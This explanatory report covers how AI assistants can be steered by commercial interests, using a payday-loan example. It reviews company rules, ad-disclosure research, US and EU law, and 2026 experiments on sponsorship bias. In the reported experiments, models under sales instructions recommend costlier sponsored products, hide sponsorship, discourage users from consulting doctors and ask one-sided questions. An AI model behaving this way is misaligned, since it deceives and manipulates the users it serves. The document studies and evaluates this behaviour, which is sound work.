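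In OpenAI's example, which resembles the borrower's situation, a user on the free plan asks about upgrading and mentions that money is tight. A good reply compares the plans and says the free one may well be enough. OpenAI explained that, because of the potential conflict of interest, the assistant should not steer people towards paid options unless these clearly fit their goals and circumstances.

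The rule did not stop a model from steering users to increase the operator's revenue. It forbade goals beyond the instructions the model had received, so an operator could still instruct the model to recommend a partner's app. Operators could also explicitly override the defaults of objectivity and honesty, although OpenAI warned that deceiving users might break its separate usage policies. OpenAI gave operators "broad latitude", trusting that those who restricted their users too much would lose out to competitors. This argument has the same weakness here as in *Zango*, because competition does little to help users who cannot see what an assistant left out.

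OpenAI holds itself to a stricter standard in ChatGPT. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes OpenAI's commitment never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time spent that doesn't benefit them. This aim covers training, which matters because a model trained on sign-up data could steer people without being instructed to.

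On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. If so, operators probably keep much the same freedom to promote partners. An operator that relies on the revenue clause should still check its current wording.

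Mowshowitz also describes new guidance for cases where a user might, on reflection, regret a request. The model should check with the user, and can ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives. This may well help people, but it also gives an assistant more chances to recommend something the user did not ask for.

A written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. In tests that OpenAI published in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Model Spec 87% of the time, compared with 72% for the much older GPT-4o. These rates cover the whole Model Spec, so they do not measure how often either model broke the rule on revenue.

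Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as published in January 2026, applies a similar rule to the company's own interests. Claude should weigh legal, financial and reputational harm that its conduct could cause Anthropic, but otherwise give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. It should assess Anthropic's products as candidly as anyone else's.

The constitution limits operators more firmly than the 2025 Model Spec does. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not use it to work against them. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should not deceive or manipulate them against their interests. An operator could therefore probably have Claude mention its partner's app first, but could not have it tell the borrower that nothing cheaper exists.

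In *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, Anthropic also ruled out ads in Claude, even ones kept apart from the answer. It argued that separate ads would still reward the company for keeping people talking. In its example, when a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant with advertising has a reason to consider whether it could sell something, as well as what the causes might be. Anthropic said it might change its mind, and promised to explain why if it did.

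### A shop's own assistant

Requiring a shop's assistant to consider every seller would be absurd. A customer who talks to a shoe shop's assistant expects to hear about that shop's shoes and can easily visit another shop. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec included an example in which a fictional store, Acme, tells its assistant not to bring up or disparage other shops and to steer customers towards Acme's products. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the assistant may decline and offer to describe similar Acme products.

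*ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) distinguishes an adviser who serves the buyer from a sales agent who serves the merchant. Tannenbaum says even the sales agent should respect the buyer's firm requirements and recommend buying nothing if no product fits. The second condition is more notable because Tannenbaum works for a company with a commercial interest in AI sales agents.

Tannenbaum also gave the small model GPT-5-nano the same five invented shopping problems under two sets of instructions. It proposed a concrete next step in all five when instructed to act as a sales representative, and in two when instructed to act as a general assistant. It clearly chose the right product in three of the five under both sets of instructions. Five cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they illustrate the risk that a borrower could get a stronger push to sign up without getting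 better advice.

A company's narrow product range becomes a problem when its assistant claims to be protecting the customer. Suppose a borrower asks the cash-advance company's own assistant for a $300 advance to repay another one. The assistant may decline and explain the risk of repeated borrowing. If it then calls the company's six-month loan "the safer choice", the borrower may think it has compared all the available options, when it has considered only what the company sells. The assistant should say that it covers only the company's products, give the loan's full cost, and admit when none of the products would reduce the harm it described.

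The assistant should also refer the borrower to free help outside the company. A nonprofit counsellor or a public directory would do, so it need not advertise competing lenders. If the borrower says they have no food or are thinking about suicide, the assistant should stop selling and give the relevant emergency contact.

The two companies differ on whether an operator may turn off this last protection. Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to give emergency contacts or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the operator's instructions. OpenAI promises easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, but its 2025 Model Spec only encouraged other operators to follow that principle. A shop that builds on OpenAI's models should therefore include this requirement in its own rule and give the assistant the emergency contacts.

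## Telling users about a commercial interest

An assistant that follows a neutrality rule may still recommend a company that pays its operator, and users would want to know this. Some operators have no such rule and rely on disclosure alone. A disclosure protects the borrower only if they notice it, understand that someone is paying, and can use that knowledge to choose differently. Researchers have studied such disclosures for more than twenty years, first in search results and on news sites, and recently in AI assistants.

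### Labels on search ads

In 2010 the big search engines marked their ads with phrases such as "Sponsored links" in small type. *Advertising Disclosures* (Edelman and Gilchrist, 2012) tested whether plainer labels would change what people clicked on. Participants used a browser window that ran through the researchers' server to find shops selling an inflatable mattress and then to look up leukaemia treatments. The server showed real search results but relabelled the ads. Each participant saw "Sponsored links", "Ads" or "Paid Advertisement", assigned at random. Of the 723 people who finished, the researchers analysed 449, mainly excluding those who had searched in another window or seen no ads.

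People who saw "Paid Advertisement" clicked 25% fewer ads than those who saw "Sponsored links", and 27% fewer than those who saw "Ads". They also reported more accurately how many ads they had clicked, which suggests they understood the page better and were not simply scared off. The label had the most effect on people without a degree and those with little internet experience.

These percentages are adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, and they make the evidence look stronger than it is. The unadjusted difference between "Paid Advertisement" and "Sponsored links" is about 18% and is not statistically significant. Nearly all of it comes from the mattress search, because people clicked on few ads when they read about leukaemia.

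Google switched from "Sponsored links" to "Ads" in November 2010, and Edelman and Gilchrist found no significant difference between the two labels. In June 2026 ChatGPT reportedly made a similar change, from "Sponsored" to "Ad". "Ad" is clearer. One participant in an earlier study that Edelman and Gilchrist describe thought that "sponsored sounds like charity". But if ChatGPT's users respond as the searchers in Edelman and Gilchrist's own study did, the new label will make little difference.

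Lewandowski, Sünkler and Kerkmann (2017), in *Are Ads on Google Search Engine Results Pages Labeled Clearly Enough?*, separated the effect of an ad label from the quality of the result. They showed 1,000 German internet users a picture of a Google page with calamari recipes and asked which results they would choose. Everyone saw the same results in the same order, but half saw an ad label on the top two. In separate tasks, only about one participant in ten could consistently identify ads.

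| Participants | Chose the top result without a label | Chose it with an ad label |
|---|---|---|
| Could identify ads consistently | 64.4% | 21.6% |
| Could not | 58.0% | 40.3% |

The label deterred both groups, but its effect was more than twice as large among people who could recognise ads. That group had only about 50 people in each condition, and participants marked a picture instead of clicking on real links.

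Many people still don't recognise paid search results. Ofcom's *Adults media use and attitudes report 2025* (2025) found that 51% of people in the UK who use search engines could identify sponsored links. The figure was 59% among over-65s but only 37% among 16 to 24-year-olds, so growing up with the internet does not seem to help. In newer Ofcom figures reported by Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, 81% said they could recognise advertising, but 52% correctly identified paid search results.

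Missing a label does not always lead people to choose badly. Sahni and Nair ran field experiments on a mobile restaurant-search service and found little evidence that ads resembling ordinary listings tricked users. Advertisers benefited mostly because users saw the ad and later clicked on the restaurant's ordinary listing, apparently after considering it. Clear disclosure suited users, advertisers and the service. However, someone choosing a restaurant can compare menus and prices first, while a borrower may get only one suggestion from an assistant, right after a warning.

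### Labels on paid articles

A paid recommendation in an assistant's reply is more like a sponsored news article than a search ad, because the promotion is part of the text. Publishers call such articles native advertising, which means paid content that looks like the material around it.

In 2016 Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans published two experiments on where to put the label on an ad written to look like an article, and how to word it. In the first, only 17 of 242 people recognised the article as an ad, according to Brandknew's *Consumers Can't Tell Native Ads From Editorial Content*. People were seven times more likely to recognise it when it was labelled "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it was labelled "brand voice" or "presented by".

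Publishers usually put the label at the top of the page. In the second experiment, Wojdynski and Evans tracked readers' eyes. According to the trade site Netimperative, 40% of readers noticed a label at the top, 90% noticed one in an outlined box in the middle of the article, and 60% noticed one at the bottom.

Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, ran a similar test on 800 US adults, most of whom read an article about mobile banking labelled as paid content from Bank of America. Only 9% of those readers recognised it as advertising. The rate was 3.4% when the article was labelled "partner content" and 12.0% when it was labelled a "paid advertisement" from the bank. Large text on a red background raised recognition to 11.0%, from 5.5% with small grey text. The true rates may be somewhat higher, since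 some readers may have thought the question about "advertising" referred only to banners.

Readers who recognised the ad rated the publisher's credibility 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.5 among those who did not. Recognition may not have caused the whole difference, because readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups. But an operator that expects to lose trust by using a clear label has a reason to keep it vague, so the team that earns the fees should not write the label.

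### Ads inside an assistant's replies

In *GenAI Advertising*, later retitled *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that guessed each user's interests from the conversation, picked a product related to the topic and mentioned it in the reply. When one participant asked for help with a cover letter, the assistant added a sentence about designing classroom materials with Canva, an online design tool.

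The researchers assigned 179 people to receive replies with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads, from either GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5. In the labelled group, every reply that contained an ad had a blue "Sponsored" link in its bottom right corner. Clicking the link opened an explanation of why the user had seen that product.

About half of the people in the labelled groups did not notice the link, and at most four clicked on it, but about 18 asked the assistant about the ads. One participant reported asking whether it was being paid to advertise and being told that it was not. An operator that labels its ads should also check that the assistant answers this question truthfully.

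People rated GPT-4o replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and more helpful than replies with no ads. Some mistook the product links for references. Replies with labelled ads scored lower than those with unlabelled ads. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of these differences is uncertain, and the researchers measured opinions rather than purchases.

### An assistant with instructions to sell

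In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. A random fifth of the books each person saw were sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while the others talked to an assistant running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

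| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

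The detection score was the share of correct answers people gave when the researchers asked which books the system had promoted. People who noticed no promotion scored zero. With the persuading assistant and no label, only 22.3% noticed any promotion, but those who did usually knew which books it had promoted.

Replacing the search page with a conversation made little difference by itself. Instructing the model to persuade had a large effect, which did not vary significantly among the five models. Persuasion was less effective when the model hid it, but about four in ten people still chose a sponsored book, and very few could tell that the model had tried to persuade them.

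The warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score but reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Labels could still be useful, because judging by the standard errors, a true reduction of about 12 points would also fit the data. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, so they compared people recruited at different times.

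Another result suggests that people saw the labels without understanding what they meant. After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and let everyone decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen labels throughout. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people read "Sponsored" as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the assistant's arguments.

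In those arguments, the assistants often praised the sponsored books and attached caveats and warnings to the others. Of the eleven techniques that the researchers coded, this one-sided caution was the strongest predictor that someone would choose a sponsored book, followed by flat, dull descriptions of the unsponsored books. The researchers didn't control when the models used each technique, so this is only an association. It is still worrying for safety redirections, in which the assistant warns about one option and then recommends another. A label on the cash-advance app doesn't disclose that the sponsorship may also have influenced the warning about the payday loan.

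An ebook costs a few dollars, and buying one is rarely urgent. People might examine a loan more carefully, or they might be in too much of a hurry to examine it at all, so we can't use these percentages to predict how a label would affect borrowers.

### Detecting ads automatically

If people cannot spot paid recommendations, software might do it for them. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors on replies from AI search services such as Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. Language models had inserted ads into some of the replies. The researchers trained the detectors on one collection of ads, then changed the style of the ads and the models that wrote them, as an advertiser trying to avoid detection might.

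The best detector, which classifies each word using the whole reply as context, found at least 98.8% of the ads in every test. A simpler detector, of a kind that could run on an ordinary phone, found 91% of the ads that resembled its training examples but only 43% of subtle ads written by newer models. Subtle ads were harder to detect than obvious ones for almost every detector.

If ads are rare, a large share of even the best detector's alarms would be false. In the main test, it wrongly flagged about 10 of the 4,316 replies without ads. At that rate, if one reply in 200 contained an ad, about three in ten alarms would be false. The detector was also less reliable at marking exactly where an ad began and ended, which software would have to do to remove it.

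All the ads in this study were added to finished replies. A payment can also influence the whole reply as the model writes it, a case Heineking and colleagues leave to future work. A more basic limit is that these detectors recognise promotional writing rather than payment. If the assistant recommends the cash-advance app in the same words it would have used without a deal, they have nothing to detect. They could also flag an enthusiastic but unpaid recommendation of a credit union.

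### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also affect the person giving the advice. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who could examine the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the students did not know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. The students discounted the advice, but not by enough. Their own estimates averaged about $14, $17 and $18 in the three groups, and those who knew about the incentive earned less than those who did not. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the students knew what to expect,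 and may have aimed higher because they expected the students to discount the advice.

In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing it would imply that the adviser was biased. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later.

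It is unclear how much of this applies to software. The borrower is unlikely to worry about insulting an assistant and can usually decide alone, so the pressure to comply may be weak. The models in Salvi and colleagues' experiment also did not exaggerate more when the books carried labels. They promoted sponsored books in nearly the same way with and without labels, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. But disclosure could still affect the people who write the system prompt. For example, a product manager could argue for a harder sell on the grounds that every reply already carries a notice.

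Disclosure can also improve advice when the adviser can avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. An operator has a similar choice when it decides whether to sign a referral deal. If it would be embarrassed to tell borrowers about the fee, it can turn down the deal or, as a neutrality rule might require, refuse payment for sign-ups that follow a warning.

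### What the law requires

US rules on labelling search ads come mainly from a general ban on deceptive practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. In June 2002 FTC staff wrote to search engine companies that their labels for paid results might not be clear enough. The staff asked for "clear and conspicuous disclosures". Whether a label meets that standard depends on its wording, size and position, and on whether anything nearby distracts from it. Edelman and Gilchrist chose "Paid Advertisement" for their experiment because the FTC had demanded that label in earlier cases about television infomercials.

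In June 2013 FTC staff wrote again, to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones. They had found that ads were becoming harder to tell apart from ordinary results, and they recommended more prominent shading or borders and unambiguous labels close to the ads. Staff also advised that a search engine that reads its results aloud should say which ones are ads, at a volume and speed that people can follow. The same reasoning would apply when a borrower talks to an assistant on the phone. These letters are guidance on how staff interpret the law and do not bind companies as a regulation would.

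The FTC's case against LendEDU is closer to the payday loan example. LendEDU ran a website that compared student loans, personal loans and credit cards, and told visitors that its information was objective and unbiased. In February 2020 the FTC alleged that the company sold higher positions and better ratings to lenders. It also said that most reviews of LendEDU on another site came from employees, their friends and family, or other associates. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 and to stop making such claims.

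LendEDU settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. Still, the case shows the risk to an operator of describing a ranking that factors in referral fees as independent advice. Claiming that the partner's app is "the safest option for you" might create a similar problem, even if a small notice elsewhere mentions sponsors, because a vague notice does not correct a specific false claim.

The European Union has a more direct rule. Point 11a of Annex I to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which has applied since May 2022, bans companies from showing consumers search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments specifically for a higher ranking. The directive treats every practice in this annex as unfair in all circumstances, so an authority does not have to prove that the missing disclosure changed what anyone bought.

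Payment can be indirect, as when a lender gets a higher position by agreeing to a larger commission per customer. The company showing the results must disclose this. An ordinary listing fee does not count unless it buys a better position. The $40 sign-up fee would probably count if it moved the cash-advance app up, but not if every lender paid the same fee and it had no effect on the order. An operator that promotes its own savings plan receives no payment from anyone, so point 11a would not obviously apply. The directive's general rules against misleading consumers still would.

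Whether a conversation counts as a search is less certain. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology is used to present them, which could include the order in which an assistant mentions lenders. Someone who asks how to get a payday loan is arguably searching for a product. That is harder to say of someone who only mentions that they cannot pay the electricity bill and gets an unrequested recommendation for the app. An operator that discloses the payment in both cases does not have to decide whether either one is a search.

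### Two disclosures for the payday loan

Suppose the budgeting service earns $40 whenever a borrower signs up for the cash-advance app. Its assistant could give this weak disclosure:

> Payday loans can trap you in debt. A safer choice is this cash-advance app, which can get you $300 today. Sign up here. Some recommendations may be sponsored.

The notice comes after the link. The borrower can't tell from "may be" whether the notice applies to this app, or from "sponsored" who pays whom. Even a borrower who understands the notice has no other option to consider.

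A strong disclosure, with invented prices, might read:

> We earn $40 if you sign up for the cash-advance app below, and nothing if you join the credit union. The credit union would charge about $4 for a $300 loan, but joining may take a few days. The app can pay you today and would charge $18, including its fee for an instant transfer. The payday loan you asked about would cost $45.

This tells the borrower about the payment before the recommendation, so they can use it to judge what follows. The operator should make the disclosure an ordinary sentence in the reply, directly before the options, rather than a banner above the conversation. Wojdynski and Evans found that readers often missed labels at the top of the page, but those labels stood apart from the article, and readers could skip straight to the text.

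Naming the credit union gives a suspicious borrower somewhere else to go. This may not be enough, since participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment also had plenty of unsponsored books to choose from. The reply therefore gives the cost of each option and states the main drawback of the one that earns the operator no fee, so that the borrower does not have to rely on the assistant's enthusiasm. Stating the exact fee may or may not help, but some borrowers would probably want to know that the operator earns more than twice what the advance costs them.

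The operator should write the sentence disclosing the payment and have its software insert it word for word. A model left to phrase the disclosure might call the app a "trusted partner", much as the models in the ebook experiment turned sponsorship into a recommendation.

None of these experiments tested this combination, so the operator should test it on users before relying on it. It could show each version to a few hundred people and ask them whether the company earns money from any of the options, and from which one. If half of them cannot answer, the disclosure has failed, even if lawyers have approved it. The operator should also compare what people choose under each version, because Salvi and colleagues found that better recognition did not clearly change behaviour.

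### What no label can repair

A disclosure cannot make up for an alternative that the assistant left out. If the assistant can draw only on a partner's catalogue, the borrower has to choose between the app and the payday loan. Telling them about the fee could then do harm, because a borrower who then distrusts the app may go back to the payday loan and pay $45 instead of $18. The operator has to add the missing options before disclosing the fee.

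A label also cannot correct a warning that the assistant would not otherwise have given. In the earlier invented example, a line in the system prompt that favoured a partner caused 20 extra redirections per hundred conversations. A label on the app would tell those 20 people that the app's maker pays the operator, but they would still take the warning for independent advice. To be honest with them, the operator would have to say that the assistant might not have warned them if it had no partner to recommend. An operator can't disclose this effect without measuring it, and once it knows of the effect, it should remove the line from the system prompt.

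## Testing a model for commercial steering before release

An operator can most directly measure whether a partner is causing extra warnings by running the same conversation many times before release, with and without the commercial interest, and comparing the replies. Several groups published related experiments in 2026. Their results show how strongly a system prompt can steer a model towards a sponsor and how easily a tester can mismeasure this effect.

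### Sponsored flights and payday lenders

In April 2026 Wu and colleagues published tests of 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In their main experiment, each model worked for a flight-booking site and had to recommend one of two flights from New York to Mumbai with similar schedules. The flight from a sponsoring airline cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost less than $700. In the system prompt, the researchers asked the model to prioritise the sponsoring airlines, but the wording left it free to recommend the cheaper flight. They drew the sponsors at random for each trial so that any preference for a particular airline would average out.

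The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, customer profile and reasoning level (whether the model reasoned in writing before answering). Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight over half the time.

In another experiment, the customer named the cheaper flight and asked to book it. The researchers counted how often the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and how often it then failed to mention the sponsorship. The ranges below cover both customer profiles and every reasoning level tested.

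| Model | Recommended the dearer flight (average) | Brought up the sponsored flight unasked | Then did not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% |
| Qwen-3 Next 80B | 70% | 31–99% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% |

On average across all the models, the sponsorship went unmentioned in 65% of these cases. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often Claude with reasoning brought up the sponsored flight. They are 28% with poorer customers and 50% with richer ones in the text, but 56% and 69% in the table.

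No model did well on every measure. Grok promoted the sponsored flight most but disclosed the sponsorship more often than the other four models. Claude almost never disclosed it, but described the sponsored flight as the better one in at most 4% of cases, compared with at least 93% for Grok. The system prompt had not asked for disclosure, and an operator can fix missing disclosures by having its software insert them.

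Models recommended the more expensive flight to well-off customers 64.1% of the time and to poorer ones 48.6%. The customers' reasons for travelling also differed, which could explain part of the gap. A well-off customer might be a neurosurgeon flying to a concert, while a poorer one might be a warehouse worker dealing with a family emergency. In some cases the difference reversed. With reasoning, Llama-4 Maverick mentioned the sponsored flight to 53% of poorer customers and 31% of richer ones. An operator whose users are short of money should test the model with such users instead of assuming that it will steer them less.

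Operators also can't assume that telling a model to be loyal to the customer will solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interests, the models often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Most other models responded to such instructions, but many fell well short of putting the customer first.

The payday loan experiment gave ten models a system prompt asking them to promote two payday lenders, Advance America and SpeedyCash, when they believed it "necessary for the user's benefit". Users then described a financial problem, such as rent due in a few days or being unable to afford a younger brother's insulin, and asked what to do. Nine of the ten models promoted the lenders in at least 60% of replies, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen-3 Next reached 100% when they used little or no reasoning. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them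 in 0% to 1% of replies.

Every condition in this experiment has a sponsor, so it can't show how often the models would have suggested a payday loan without one. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers decided that a reply promoted a lender. The financial incentive is the reverse of the one in the running example, since here the operator earns money from the dangerous product and profits if the model omits the warning.

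### Three errors in a repeat of the experiments

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in May on ten models with downloadable weights, including two Qwen models from early 2026, and on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The ten downloadable models recommended the more expensive flight in 47% of trials on average, from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The basic result therefore holds well beyond the models Wu and colleagues chose.

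Working from the published description alone, Maier and colleagues first got badly wrong numbers. Three errors in their software were responsible, and none of them produced an error message:

- They used a language model as a judge to label the replies, and limited its output to 64 tokens (short pieces of text). A judge that reasons before answering used up the limit and returned nothing, so the software recorded every reply as unclear. The rate for the dearer flight came out at 4.7% when it should have been about 65%.
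- Some models returned their answer in a field meant for reasoning. The software stored an empty reply, which lowered the count of replies that brought up the sponsored flight.
- The judge could read the model's private reasoning, which repeated the word "sponsoring" from the system prompt. The judge took this as disclosure to the customer. Undisclosed sponsorship came out at 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.

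An operator that made any of these mistakes could release a heavily biased assistant with a clean test report. A tester can catch them by reading a few dozen raw replies next to their labels.

Even with the errors fixed, the results depended on which model judged the replies. On the same 1,000 replies, GPT-4o counted 47% as recommending the more expensive flight, gpt-oss-120b counted 65%, and GPT-4o mini counted 71%. A tester who changes judges between two versions of an assistant could see a 24-point change even if both versions behave the same.

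One similarity to the original study is probably a coincidence. Maier and colleagues fitted a statistical model to GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices and got a baseline coefficient of 0.81, close to the 0.86 that Wu and colleagues reported. But 0.86 appears to be a probability, while 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 0.69.

In the same analysis, raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations by no more than 5 percentage points at any level of customer wealth, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed them by about 80 points. The instruction to favour sponsors seems to have mattered much more than the amount they paid. An operator therefore cannot assume that a small commission will have a small effect on the model, although a large one gives the operator's staff more reason to write the instruction.

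Maier and colleagues measured promotion in the payday loan experiment by counting keywords. By this measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000. The keywords included "payday loan" as well as the sponsors' names, so a reply that said "avoid payday loans" would count as promotion. The researchers read 30 random replies and estimated this over-count at below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to support that figure, because even if none was miscounted, the true rate could be almost 10%. Promotion rates would still be very high after a correction of that size, but keywords will not work for testing safety redirections, because nearly every good reply to the borrower contains the words "payday loan".

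### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues also tested whether customers could counter the steering by adding a short request to their message. In it, they asked the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. This cut recommendations of the more expensive flight from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten models with downloadable weights, and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models.

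The table may account for little of the reduction, because the request also told the model how to choose. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight, without a table, cut the rate to 2.4%. Telling the model to disregard instructions about sponsors cut it to 3.7%, while asking it to act as an independent travel adviser left it at 20.1%.

By comparison, GPT-4o's steering rate fell from 45% to 26% when a line in the system prompt told it to serve only the customer. An operator could make the stronger method the default by having the assistant show the cost of every option before it recommends one.

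A table would help the borrower less than the traveller, because the two flights differed mainly in price, while the loans also differ in speed and in the risk of repeated borrowing. A table also lists only the lenders the assistant has information about, and it comes too late to undo an unnecessary warning. Maier and colleagues did not test the request in the payday loan experiment, and they doubt that someone in financial distress can shop around.

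### Increasing the sales pressure

Petrova and Burden wrote 32 scenarios about health, finance, law, travel and shopping, in which the products with the highest profit margins could also do the most harm. They ran each scenario with five system prompts that put increasing emphasis on sales. The first described a neutral assistant, the second told it to help customers find suitable products, the third mentioned sales targets, and the fourth mentioned maximum revenue. The fifth called revenue the only metric and told the assistant to leave out caveats that might make a customer hesitate.

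One AI model played the customer over several turns, and another scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for how far the assistant went along with the harm. Petrova and Burden counted a score of 7 or more as a severe failure. Under the most extreme prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 had no severe failures, and GPT-5.2 failed severely in 2% of scenarios. The rate was 17% for Llama 3.3 70B, 26% to 29% for Mistral Large, Qwen 3 235B and DeepSeek V3.2, 32% for Gemini 3 Pro and 41% for Grok 4.1.

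Petrova and Burden found that assistants steered users away from health professionals in 37 of the roughly 500 conversations that scored 5 or more. Grok 4.1 told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions, and discouraged them from asking a doctor. A borrower would face the same problem if an assistant told them they didn't need to talk to a debt counsellor.

Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and one of the eight models tested, and it got the best result. Petrova and Burden checked for favouritism by having GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score 450 conversations from related scenarios. All three judges rated Claude models better than the others by similar margins. Human scores for 100 conversations also correlated strongly with Opus 4.5's (r = 0.84). Bias towards Claude is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking, but despite the correlation, people might put a different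 number of conversations above the cut-off of 7. The checks also did not cover the customers' messages, which another Claude model wrote.

The neutral prompt, which put customer safety first, was a useful comparison. The average score under it was close to the minimum, but Mistral Large still offered to help a 19-year-old hide a trip to Syria from their parents. Without the neutral condition, a tester might have blamed that failure on sales pressure.

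Petrova and Burden also describe "selective warnings", which the assistant gave only when they did not threaten revenue. This behavior is closer to a trigger effect than anything in the flight experiments. But the researchers don't report how often it occurred, and their most extreme prompt told the assistant to drop caveats.

### Biasing only the questions

An assistant can also steer a user before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this in September with newer models. GPT-6 Sol asked a simulated shopper one question about two products. A separate recommender, which was not told which product had a sponsor, then chose one of them or advised buying neither.

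When GPT-6 Sol had neutral instructions for asking its question, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). The rate was also 40% when GPT-6 Sol was told that the platform would benefit from one product but was instructed to stay helpful. It rose to 70% when the instructions told GPT-6 Sol to ask about the sponsored product's strongest feature and leave out its rival's. Under those instructions, 12 of the 40 shoppers got a product that suited their needs less well than the one they got with the neutral question, and none got a better one. Gemini 3.6 Flash made the same choices when Li gave it the same questions and answers.

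In one example, the assistant asks two shoppers whether comfort or battery life matters more to them in a pair of headphones. Both truthfully answer comfort, so the assistant recommends the more comfortable pair. This is right for one shopper, but the other cares most about a feature the assistant never asked about, and the rival pair is far better on that feature. Because the two conversations are identical, a reader could not tell which shopper got poor advice.

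An assistant could steer the borrower in the same way by asking "Do you need the money today?" but not how much the fee matters. If the borrower says yes, recommending the cash-advance app follows logically. A judge that checks only whether the recommendation fits the conversation would approve it. In Li's experiment, the judge rated all 20 of the biased conversations it saw as consistent, although five had left the shopper clearly worse off. A separate check on whether the question covered the real trade-off flagged all 20, so a tester should score the questions as well as the final recommendation.

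The effect is easy to overstate because the shoppers and their preferences were artificial, every product pair followed the same template, and only an explicit instruction to ask one-sided questions caused harm.

The assistant's assigned role may also affect its recommendations. Li cites Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), an experiment that varied which party a shopping agent represented. According to its subtitle, role assignment induces sponsorship bias in the models' recommendations. An operator should therefore test the exact role it plans to use, because a model told "you work for our lending partners" may recommend different products than one told "you work for the borrower."

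### What the published tests leave out

| Study | Models | Comparison without commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 23, including GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast | None |
| Maier and colleagues | Ten with downloadable weights, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | None |
| Petrova and Burden | Eight, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 | Neutral assistant |
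| Li | GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash | Neutral question |

These experiments mostly test promotion. None measures whether a sponsor makes an assistant more likely to warn a user and then send them to the sponsor's product, and as of early December 2026 there seems to be no published test of this. The experiments that put models under direct sales pressure also used models that are no longer the newest, so their rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

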